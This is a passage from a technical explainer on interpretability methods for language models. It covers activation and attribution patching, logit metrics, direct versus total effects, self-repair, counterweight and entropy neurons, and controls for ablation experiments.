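In the table, it is −3 in the first row and +3 in the second. Measurements on attention heads show that it can be large. The rankings of heads by each direction had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task where one word changed between singular and plural. On the sentences about John and Mary, with all the names replaced, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

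The interaction is small if the two prompts have similar effects on the component and on the rest of the model, so patching in either direction gives similar results when the prompts are closely matched. But close matching can also make patching miss components. When the names were only swapped, ranking components by noising would have left out all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help the model use the fact that a name occurs twice. When all the names were replaced, one of these heads ranked second.

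Even the sign of an effect can depend on the rest of the network. One of GPT-2's "negative name mover" heads lowers the correct name's lead by 1.25 in the intact model, but raises it by 0.27 once the heads that promote the correct name are ablated.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, propose a narrower check that measures a component's effect twice, once with a particular upstream component unchanged and once with it altered. Each measurement takes a pair of runs, and ordinary patching, one component at a time, leaves out the second pair. For one connection between two attention heads in GPT-2 small's circuit, altering the upstream head changed the downstream head's effect by a median of only 2.6% of its typical size. The same four runs on a neuron would show whether it suppresses A only while some earlier neuron is active.

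### Lowering A or raising its rivals

Suppose the vocabulary has just three tokens, A, B and C, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Three different neurons might change them as follows:

| Change | Logits | Probabilities | A minus B | Centred logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 1 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Lower A by 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 42%, 42%, 16% | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, −0.67 |
| Raise B and C by 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 42%, 42%, 16% | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, −0.67 |
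| Raise B by 1 | 2, 2, 0 | 47%, 47%, 6% | 0 | 0.67, 0.67, −1.33 |

Lowering A and raising both of its rivals produce identical predictions, because the logits in these two rows differ only by a constant, which the softmax removes. Raising B alone produces different predictions and doesn't suppress A in any useful sense. Yet in all three cases, A's lead over B falls from 1 to 0 and A's probability falls as well.

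Both guides prefer the logit difference as a metric. In the name sentences, the difference between "Mary" and "John" isn't affected by components that raise every name's logit equally, so it is useful for finding which parts of a model matter for the task. But Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the difference can change because of either answer's logit, so they advise looking at each logit separately.

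To do this, we first remove the arbitrary constant by subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary from every logit. With three tokens, changing one logit moves the average a lot, so A's centred logit falls in the last row even though the neuron affected only B. In a vocabulary of 50,000, raising B's logit by 1 raises the average by 0.00002, so B's centred logit rises by almost exactly 1 and A's hardly changes.

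Centring is still a convention. A neuron that raises the logits of half the vocabulary by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged appears, after centring, to raise the first half by 0.5 and lower the second by 0.5. So there is no fact about whether GPT-2's partition neurons promote one half of the vocabulary or suppress the other.

A's log probability needs no centring, but for small changes it mixes the same two influences:

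$$\Delta \log p_A \approx \Delta \ell_A - \sum_i p_i\, \Delta \ell_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. A's log probability falls if A's logit falls or if a likely rival's logit rises, so it's a good measure of whether A became less likely relative to other tokens. The centred logits then show which logits changed.

In an exploratory experiment on Gemma-2-2B, copying the activations of selected layer-19 neurons from a prompt about San Francisco into one about Dallas cut the logit lead of "Austin" over "Sacramento" by 5.7. Almost all of this change came from an increase in the "Sacramento" logit, while the "Austin" logit barely changed. The smaller lead alone would have been equally consistent with suppression of "Austin".

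Another weakness of plain probability is that it can't fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda swapped names, the right name had an average probability of 3% in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. Patching one of the two heads known to suppress the right name lowered it by 2.2 points, too little to stand out from other heads. When they replaced every name with an unrelated one, the probability was only 0.05% and they detected neither head. Using the logit difference, they detected both heads in each case.

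A patch that disrupts the model in general can also look like evidence of inhibition, because disruption tends to flatten the model's predictions, lowering the probabilities of likely tokens and raising those of unlikely ones. Suppose A is unlikely on the clean prompt and likely on the corrupted one, as it often will be if something suppresses it. Disruption would then raise A's probability under noising and lower it under denoising, just as patching an inhibitory neuron would. To rule this out, we can check whether other likely tokens also became less likely, and whether adding a random vector of the same length has the same effect.

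### Suppressing the wrong answer or constructing the right one

Negation is a natural place to look for inhibition. To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model might promote animals in general and then suppress amphibians, or it might construct a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes mammals directly. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested both hypotheses in *How Language Models Process Negation*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They found that the models do both, but that construction is more central.

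They first looked for the layers that matter. In one experiment, they let the last position attend only to the first token, in a few layers at a time. In Llama, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when they did this around layer 14. They then multiplied the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18 by the unembedding matrix and had another language model examine the tokens that each output promoted or demoted most.

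For more than 80% of the prompts, the promoted tokens in at least one layer included one related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" when the prompt excluded gases. For more than 30%, the demoted tokens included one related to the excluded concept, such as "Europeans" when the prompt excluded Europe. These figures count prompts with a recognisable token on the list and don't measure how far any logit moved, so we can't use them to work out how much of the final answer comes from each mechanism.

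All of this evidence for suppression concerns attention. For the MLPs, Zhou and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an MLP's output as a sum of a few learned directions, or latents. They looked in Llama's later layers for the latents that contributed most to the right answer's lead over the wrong one. They inspected about 50 latents for each of roughly 20 prompts and found 13 interpretable ones across eight prompts. One promoted "Windows" in response to a request for operating systems that are not open source. The tokens these latents demoted were mostly uninterpretable.

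This is some evidence that late MLPs handle negation by promotion. The selection didn't favour promotion, since a latent that lowered the wrong answer would have scored as well as one that raised the right answer. But 13 latents are a small sample, and each may combine the output of many neurons. A latent can also lower a particular wrong answer even if its most demoted tokens have no recognisable theme. Measuring each latent's effect on the two answers separately, with centred logits, would be a more direct test.

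### Scoring every neuron with a gradient

Llama 3.1 8B has more than 450,000 MLP neurons, so patching each of them on many prompts is expensive. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For a metric $m$, the estimated effect of a neuron's response is

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a_c - a_r)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

One backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron. If $m$ is A's centred logit, neurons with strongly negative scores are candidates for inhibiting A. Arora and colleagues point out that the sign of the activation doesn't determine the sign of the score.

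Arora and colleagues used scores of this kind to find the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. Their prompts came in pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", and the metric was the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. They scored neurons on 300 pairs for each type of sentence, kept the highest-scoring ones, set the others to their means, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice, and about 200 reproduced it almost perfectly.

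Because the metric is a difference, the agreement circuit could consist of neurons that raise "are", neurons that lower "is", or both. Taking the gradient of each centred logit separately would distinguish these cases. Arora and colleagues' Dallas circuit includes only neurons with sufficiently positive scores, so it leaves out any neuron that lowers the combined score of the five leading tokens.

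Scores also vary considerably between examples and methods. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared the top 10% of neurons on each of 1,000 examples of a task. Typically, only about 4% of an example's top neurons were also in the top 10% for at least half the other examples. When two scoring methods were applied to the same task, only 16% of the neurons selected by either method were selected by both. A negative score on one prompt is therefore a reason to patch the neuron, but weak evidence about what it does in general.

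### When the gradient has the wrong sign

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in activation, but patching often makes a large change, so the gradient can misestimate the patch's effect. Suppose that raising a neuron's activation by $\delta$ changes A's logit by $0.4\delta - 0.15\delta^2$. The gradient at $\delta = 0$ is 0.4, so for an increase of 1 the estimated effect is 0.4 and the true effect is 0.25. For an increase of 4, the estimate is 1.6 but the true effect is −0.8, so the neuron appears to promote A when the increase actually suppresses it.

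Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the first term that the gradient omits to flag such cases. For one neuron, their reliability score is

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|m''(a)\,\delta^2|}{2\,|m'(a)\,\delta|}$$

where $m'$ and $m''$ are the slope and curvature of the metric. In the example, the score is 0.375 for the small change and 1.5 for the large one. A score near 1 or above means that curvature can cancel or reverse the estimate.

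Zhang and Wang found that the curvature comes mainly from the layers after the neuron rather than from its own activation function. Across three families of models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with local curvature made it worse. They instead use the curvature of the whole network, and for large changes they divide the path into several steps. With five steps, this correction reduced the error in Llama-3.1-8B by up to 82%.

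Earlier work had found similar problems. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, a 2023 paper on connections between components, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in true patching effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. *AtP* (2024) found that gradients miss important attention components when the softmax is saturated, because its slope is then close to zero.

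Arora and colleagues used two alternatives, integrated gradients and RelP. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between $a_r$ and $a_c$. If only one neuron changes and the steps are fine enough, the result equals the true effect of patching, but this takes many backward passes. RelP takes only one. It treats each nonlinear part of the network as a fixed multiplier. For instance, SiLU is $x\sigma(x)$, and RelP holds $\sigma(x)$ at its current value.

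Using a fixed multiplier instead of SiLU's slope can correct a wrong sign. Suppose a later neuron's gate value rises from −3 to 1, so that SiLU's output rises by 0.87. SiLU's slope at −3 is about −0.09, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.35. The fixed multiplier of 0.047 predicts a rise of 0.19, which is too small but has the right sign. If the gate value rises only to −1.28, however, SiLU's output falls, and the fixed multiplier gives the wrong sign.

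In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds of estimate with true patching on the name sentences. For the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with ordinary gradients and 0.956 with RelP. These correlations are for whole layers, not single neurons. RelP gives only one multiplier per neuron, so it can't show an effect that changes direction partway.

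### Scaling one neuron through a range of values

To see whether an effect changes direction, we can set the neuron to a series of values and measure the logits at each one. A convenient way is to move from the resting value $a_0$ towards the actual activation $a$:

$$a(\alpha) = a_0 + \alpha\,(a - a_0)$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the neuron is at rest, and at $\alpha = 1$ the model is unchanged. If the neuron inhibits A, A's centred logit should be lower at $\alpha = 1$ than at $\alpha = 0$. A steady fall between the two is stronger evidence than a curve that rises and falls, because the result then doesn't depend on the exact size of the response.

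In a similar experiment, Arora and colleagues multiplied the activation of neuron 8079 in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions about state capitals. Scaling this neuron alone could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions. They tracked the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question separately. This is better than tracking a single difference, although each probability still depends on the rival tokens.

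Neuron 3428 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B is harder to interpret. It has some of the model's largest negative activations, including on the last word of "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Setting it to zero reduced the lead of "Austin" over "Dallas" by about 0.13, but increased the lead of "Austin" over "Sacramento". So the neuron seems to raise "Austin" relative to "Dallas" but lower it relative to "Sacramento". Without each token's centred logit, we can't say whether it affects "Austin" at all.

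A wider sweep of changes to the neuron's activation compared "Austin" with "the", a common word that was also a likely continuation. Adding between 0.25 and 2 to the activation slightly increased the lead of "Austin" over "the", while large changes in either direction sharply reduced it. Testing only a large increase would have made the neuron look like a suppressor of "Austin", and testing only a large decrease would have made it look like a promoter.

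Normalisation could produce this pattern without any suppression. Suppose the neuron's output vector $w$ is at right angles both to the residual stream $h$ and to the direction that separates "Austin" from "the". If we ignore later layers and push the activation by $t$, the lead becomes

$$\text{lead}(t) = \frac{\text{lead}(0)}{\sqrt{1 + t^2\,|w|^2/|h|^2}}$$

Because $t$ is squared, its sign doesn't matter. A push in either direction that is as long as the stream reduces the lead by 29%, even though the neuron writes nothing for or against either word. Gemma 2 also normalises each MLP's output before adding it to the stream, so a large push on one neuron shrinks what the layer's other neurons write. Later layers may add to the effect.

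A sweep is therefore most informative within the range of activations the neuron has on real text. Pushes beyond that range mostly test how the model responds to an unusually large vector. If the lead falls for both signs, that should count as evidence of inhibition only if A's centred logit falls by more than it does for a push of the same length in a random direction.

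## Whether ablation measures the neuron or the network's reaction

Normalisation is only one way the rest of a network reacts when we change a neuron. Later neurons and attention heads read the neuron's output, so ablating the neuron changes their outputs too. If token A's logit rises after the ablation, the neuron may have been lowering that logit directly. But it may also have been raising the logit directly while activating a later neuron that lowered it by more.

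### Direct and total effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate these cases with two terms from causal inference. A neuron's total effect is the difference it makes once everything after it has reacted. Its direct effect is the difference it makes if everything after it keeps its original output. Let $a$ be the neuron's activation, $a_0$ its resting value, and $L(a)$ the outputs of all later components, including the divisor of the final normalisation. With signs chosen so that a positive effect means that the neuron raises the target $T$,

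$$\text{total} = T\big(a, L(a)\big) - T\big(a_0, L(a_0)\big), \qquad \text{direct} = T\big(a, L(a)\big) - T\big(a_0, L(a)\big)$$

To measure both:

1. Run the model normally and save the output of every later component.
2. Run it again with the neuron at its resting value, but overwrite each later component's output with the saved one. The change in the target gives the direct effect.
3. Run it once more with the neuron at rest and the later components free to react. This gives the total effect.

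Suppose neuron N rests at 0, has an activation of 2 on some text, and adds 1 to token A's logit per unit of activation. A later ReLU neuron, M, has a pre-activation 1 less than 1.5 times N's activation, and subtracts 1.5 from A's logit per unit of its own activation. The rest of the model contributes 5 to the logit.

| Run | N | M | A's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 2 | 5 + 2 − 3 = 4 |
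| N at rest, M held at its normal value | 0 | 2 | 5 + 0 − 3 = 2 |
| N at rest, M free to react | 0 | 0 | 5 + 0 − 0 = 5 |

The direct effect is 4 − 2 = 2 and the total effect is 4 − 5 = −1, so ablating N raises A even though N's own output also raises A.

The working definition of inhibition uses the total effect, so N does inhibit A on this text. But it does so only through M, so it would be wrong to say that N's output vector itself suppresses A. The difference matters for editing the model. Adding one more unit of N's output vector before M reads the stream lowers A by 1.25, because it adds 1 directly and takes away 2.25 through M, while adding it after M raises A by 1.

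A neuron directly affects only the prediction at its own token position. Any effect on later positions is indirect, because it goes through attention.

We can find out where a reaction comes from by releasing the later components in groups, for example attention first, then the MLPs, then the normalisation. If the groups interact, the share of the reaction attributed to each will depend on the order in which we release them.

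### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found that, in most layers and on most prompts, the damage from ablating a layer's attention or MLP output was smaller than that output's direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablation also deprives later layers of input. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts whose completion is a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each ablation, they replaced one layer's attention or MLP output with its output on other prompts and measured the change in the centred logit of the model's top answer.

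Two reactions explained the gap. When they ablated an attention layer that promoted the answer, a later attention layer often promoted it more than before, which they called the Hydra effect. The second reaction came from late MLP layers, which tended to lower the top answer's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. These reactions were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the ablated attention layer explained 92% of the variation in the reaction, and almost all of that reaction came from the MLPs.

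Earlier work had suggested dropout as the cause, because it switches off random parts of a network during training and so rewards redundancy. The Chinchilla model is evidence against this explanation, because it was trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads instead of whole layers, and ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They measured self-repair as the change in the right token's logit after ablating a head, minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it was larger than the head's direct effect, so ablating a head that promoted the right token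 raised that token's logit, as in the example of N.

Rushing and Nanda attributed part of the self-repair to individual MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts $0.7x$. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. They call the neuron's normal subtraction erasure and the loss of that subtraction anti-erasure. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. When they ablated one head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the most responsive neurons differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens.

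The final normalisation accounted for another part, roughly 30% of the ablated head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this number as a rough guide, because they computed it on the 2% of tokens where each head mattered most and limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%. They also measured it on attention heads. A single MLP neuron usually adds much less to the residual stream than a head does, so removing it should normally change the normalisation scale less.

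### Counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts responsible for "self-repair" were already active before the ablation, although the term suggests that a spare part switches on when another fails. They asked the instruction-trained versions of four models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) whether short factual statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted, and used only the pairs that the model judged correctly, between 478 and 598 per model.

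In each model, they found one or two MLP neurons that accounted for much of the verdict, which they call the core. Replacing the core neurons' activations with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the right answer's lead over the wrong one.

They then graded this intervention. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner statement, and $m$ the midpoint between them. Replacing $a$ with any value $v$ is a dose of

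$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value. A dose of 0 sets it midway between those two values, where it carries no information about the verdict. A dose below −1 pushes it past the partner's value.

Ordinary ablations also apply doses, but the experimenter doesn't choose their size. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, more than a full swap. On the false statement it is a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal the ablation was supposed to remove. The mean over a balanced set of statements would be close to 2, a dose of about 0. But when a pair's two activations are close together, even a small gap between the mean and their midpoint is a large dose, and mean ablation reached doses of up to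 5.1 in magnitude. Resampling from a balanced set of similar statements gives a dose of roughly +1 or −1, depending on whether the draw comes from a statement of the same kind or the opposite kind.

To measure what other neurons contributed with the core at a given dose, they replaced a later neuron's activation with its value on the partner statement, whose core they had dosed in the same way. They then recorded how much of the right answer's lead disappeared, which is a total effect. The number is positive if the neuron was supporting the right answer and negative if it was opposing it.

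They studied 81 units that could be affected by the core, all chosen because their output vectors raise or lower words to do with truth or falsity. Most were MLP neurons, and the rest were directions in attention heads and MLP layers. Between doses of +1 and −1, the contribution $E$ of most of them was close to a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda$$

where $c$ and $\gamma$ are constants for each unit. (The fits they used for prediction allow $c$ to differ between true and false statements.) The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81. In 52 of these it was negative, so the unit opposed the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights, and the 16 with positive slopes relays.

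Several counterweights changed sides as the dose deepened. The table adds their contributions on true and false statements, in logits:

| Model | Counterweight | Normal (+1) | Full swap (−1) | Far past a swap (−7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Layer 23, neuron 8972 | −0.10 | +0.04 | +0.25 |
| Gemma | Layer 38, neuron 7088 | −2.1 | +1.1 | +3.9 |
| Qwen | Layer 27, neuron 13033 | −5.7 | −1.0 | +8.7 |
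| Mistral | Layer 31, neuron 8773 | −1.5 | +0.1 | +3.2 |

A counterweight that always opposes the core's signal opposes the right answer when the core signals it, and supports the right answer when an experimenter makes the core signal the wrong one. For the Mistral neuron, the fitted line is about $E = -0.39 - 0.40\lambda$ per statement, so its opposition is 0.79 normally, 0.39 when the core carries no information, and about zero after a full swap. Ablating the core to its midpoint would raise the neuron's contribution by 0.40, because it would remove part of what the neuron opposes in the intact model. This rise might be mistaken for the neuron compensating for the ablation, which is why Ahmad and colleagues call self-repair a semblance.

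The straight-line fit supports this interpretation, because a backup component that switches on at some level of damage should show no change up to that level and a rise after it. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at +½ and −½, explaining 65% to 91% of their variance, depending on the model. A quadratic curve through the same three points predicted those contributions better, so the results are evidence for a gradual response but not an exactly linear one.

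The weights provide further evidence. In all four models, slopes tended to be steeper for units whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output vector (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). The featured counterweights also changed sides in the base models, which had no instruction training.

The largest reversals in the table are weaker evidence about how the neurons normally operate. At −7, the core has moved four times as far as a full swap, to values it would not take on these statements. All four models answer wrongly by −3. Within the normal range, only the Gemma neuron substantially supports the right answer, while the Llama and Mistral neurons end up near zero and the Qwen neuron still opposes it. Beyond −1, the responses start to level off and most of the fitted lines no longer match them.

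The Qwen neuron is an example of a counterweight acting in an intact model. Its output vector lowers "false", and because it is in the last layer, only the normalisation that follows can alter its effect. The neuron opposes the right answer on both true and false statements, so its activation must be higher on false ones. It therefore lowers "false" most when "false" is correct, like the suppression neurons in GPT-2, which are most active just before the words they suppress.

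Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Small on the sentences about John and Mary, using two heads that promote the right name as the core. Of the ten later heads in the known circuit, seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope by far belonged to a head that other researchers had already identified as suppressing the right name. A second suppressing head had a curved response. When the team held the steepest head at its swapped value, the second head's response became nearly linear and its slope almost quadrupled, from −0.07 to −0.27, so the steepest head had been masking most of the second head's reaction to the core.

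These results come from a true-or-false task and a task about names, and from units chosen in advance. They show that a later neuron's increased support after an ablation isn't enough to identify it as a spare, which would contribute nothing in the intact model and become active only after damage. They don't rule out that spares exist.

### Layers that correct the layer before

This kind of opposition also appears without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Layers further apart mostly did not. GPT-2 and Phi did not show this pattern.

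Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the next layer was reacting by scaling one layer's contribution from zero to double before the next layer read it. The next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion to the contribution. When they removed the contribution entirely, some layers wrote in the direction of what was missing, which looks like self-repair. The researchers caution that complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

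The correction is selective. Among the strongest directions in a layer's output, many drew a response of about −1 from the next layer, which cancels the write completely. The next layer reinforced another group, with a response of about +0.5. Judging by the cosines, MLPs did most of the correcting.

These measurements concern whole layers, but they suggest a limit on what direct effects can show about neurons in the first two thirds of such models, where the pattern is strongest. A neuron's output vector may point clearly towards a word while the next layer removes most of what the neuron writes. In that case, the direct effect correctly describes what the neuron writes but is a poor guide to the model's prediction.

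### Entropy neurons

In the last layer, no later neuron or head can react, but the final normalisation still can. It divides the stream by a number $S$ that grows with the stream's length. If an ablation changes the divisor from $S$ to $S'$, Rushing and Nanda show that a token's logit changes by

$$\Delta\,\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} \;-\; \frac{S}{S'}\,D$$

where $D$ is the direct effect that the ablation removes. Suppose the token's centred logit is 15, the neuron adds 0.2 to it, and removing the neuron shortens the stream so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The rescaling adds 0.30 and the lost contribution takes away about 0.20, so the logit rises by 0.10. The neuron looks like a suppressor of a word that it promotes.

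Some neurons work almost entirely through this divisor. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), studied entropy neurons, which have unusually long output vectors that barely affect any logit directly. They found that the unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small maps about a dozen of the stream's 768 directions to nearly zero, and that the entropy neurons write almost exclusively in those directions. This makes the stream longer without favouring any token, so the normalisation shrinks all the centred logits.

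Suppose that, without an entropy neuron, the stream has a length of 10, and that the neuron adds a vector of length 7.5 at right angles to it. The length becomes 12.5, so ablating the neuron multiplies every centred logit by 1.25:

| Token | Logit with the neuron | Logit after ablation | Probability with the neuron | Probability after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.5 | 87% | 92% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 12% | 8% |
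| C | −2 | −2.5 | 2% | 1% |

The neuron lowers the model's confidence without changing the order of the tokens. Someone who measured only A would therefore conclude that the neuron inhibits A, and someone who measured only C that it excites C. These conclusions would be reversed on a text where C was the most likely token. The effect satisfies the working definition for A on this text, but the neuron doesn't suppress A in particular.

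To separate the two routes, Stolfo and colleagues set one last-layer neuron at a time to its mean and measured how much the model's loss changed, once with the normalisation divisor recomputed and once with it frozen at its value from the intact run. They tested six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen ones in GPT-2 Small on 25,600 tokens. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for the random neurons, but it removed a substantial part of the effect for the entropy neurons, and for some of them only a small fraction remained. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in other models, including Pythia, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

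They measured the absolute change in loss, which shows how much of an effect goes through the divisor but not its direction. To test for inhibition, we would freeze the divisor in the same way and measure A's centred logit. If the logit still rises when we ablate a last-layer neuron, the neuron was directly lowering it. If the logit rises only when the divisor is free to change, the neuron was changing the scale. Freezing only the last divisor isn't enough for a neuron in an earlier layer, because every later block has its own normalisation.

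Ahmad and colleagues checked whether a changing divisor could explain the counterweights, using 50 pairs of statements in each of three models. The change in the divisor could account for at most 4.5% of the change in a featured counterweight's contribution. It also couldn't have reversed the contribution's sign, because the divisor is positive. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate of roughly 30%, because deleting a head usually shortens the stream, while swapping a core neuron's activation for another one need not.

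Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Freezing the divisor wouldn't expose these neurons, because they affect the logits directly. If ablating a neuron raises a rare token's logit, we should check whether the logits of equally rare tokens rise as much before deciding that the neuron suppresses that token.

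### Values outside the normal range

An ablation can also create an effect by giving a neuron a value it never has, or one that conflicts with the rest of the network. This is part of what Li and Janson call spoofing. For example, zero may be a normal activation for a neuron that responds to French, but not in the middle of a French paragraph, where other such neurons are active.

Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M and measured how the final normalisation's divisor changed. Among the 2% of tokens where the head mattered most, the divisor shrank for 100% with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resampling. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though the head had been promoting it. In this model, the last attention layer and the last MLP layer run in parallel, so only the normalisation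 could have changed in response.

Resampling is therefore a useful check on zero ablation. If A rises when we set a neuron to zero but not when we set it to values from ordinary texts, the choice of zero probably caused the rise. A single draw isn't enough, since McGrath and colleagues used 15 other prompts per ablation and still found large differences between draws. If the draws fall into two groups, as they did for the true-or-false core neurons, reporting each group is better than reporting their average.

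Ablating random neurons from the same layer tests whether the effect is specific to the neuron under study. If ablating almost any of them raises A as much, the effect is not specific. This test is too easy to pass if the neuron writes much more than the others do. For instance, entropy neurons have unusually long output vectors, and Stolfo and colleagues chose their 100 comparison neurons at random. Their comparison shows that entropy neurons are unusual, but not whether this is due to the direction or the length of their output vectors. They also found that neurons that write more into the ignored directions depend more on the divisor, which is better evidence that direction matters.

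A stricter comparison matches neurons by the length of the write that the ablation removes, $|a - a_0|$ times the length of $w_{\text{out}}$, on the same tokens. Matching the length of $w_{\text{out}}$ alone isn't enough, because a long output vector has little effect if the ablation hardly changes the activation. Matching damage to the whole model, as Kong and colleagues did with perplexity, doesn't control for the length of the write either, because two ablations can do equal damage with writes of very different lengths.

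Two writes of the same length can affect the normalisation very differently. Suppose a stream of length 20 includes a write of length 2. If the write is at right angles to everything else in the stream, removing it leaves a length of 19.9, and the logits grow by 0.5%. If it points along the stream, removing it leaves a length of 18, and they grow by 11%. A comparison matched for output length should therefore also freeze the divisors, or at least report how much they changed.

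None of these controls would reveal what neuron N does in the example at the start. Its resting value is normal, normalisation doesn't contribute to the effect, and random neurons of the same size probably wouldn't affect A in a similar way. The rise in A is real and specific to N, and only holding M at its original value shows that N's own output was raising A.
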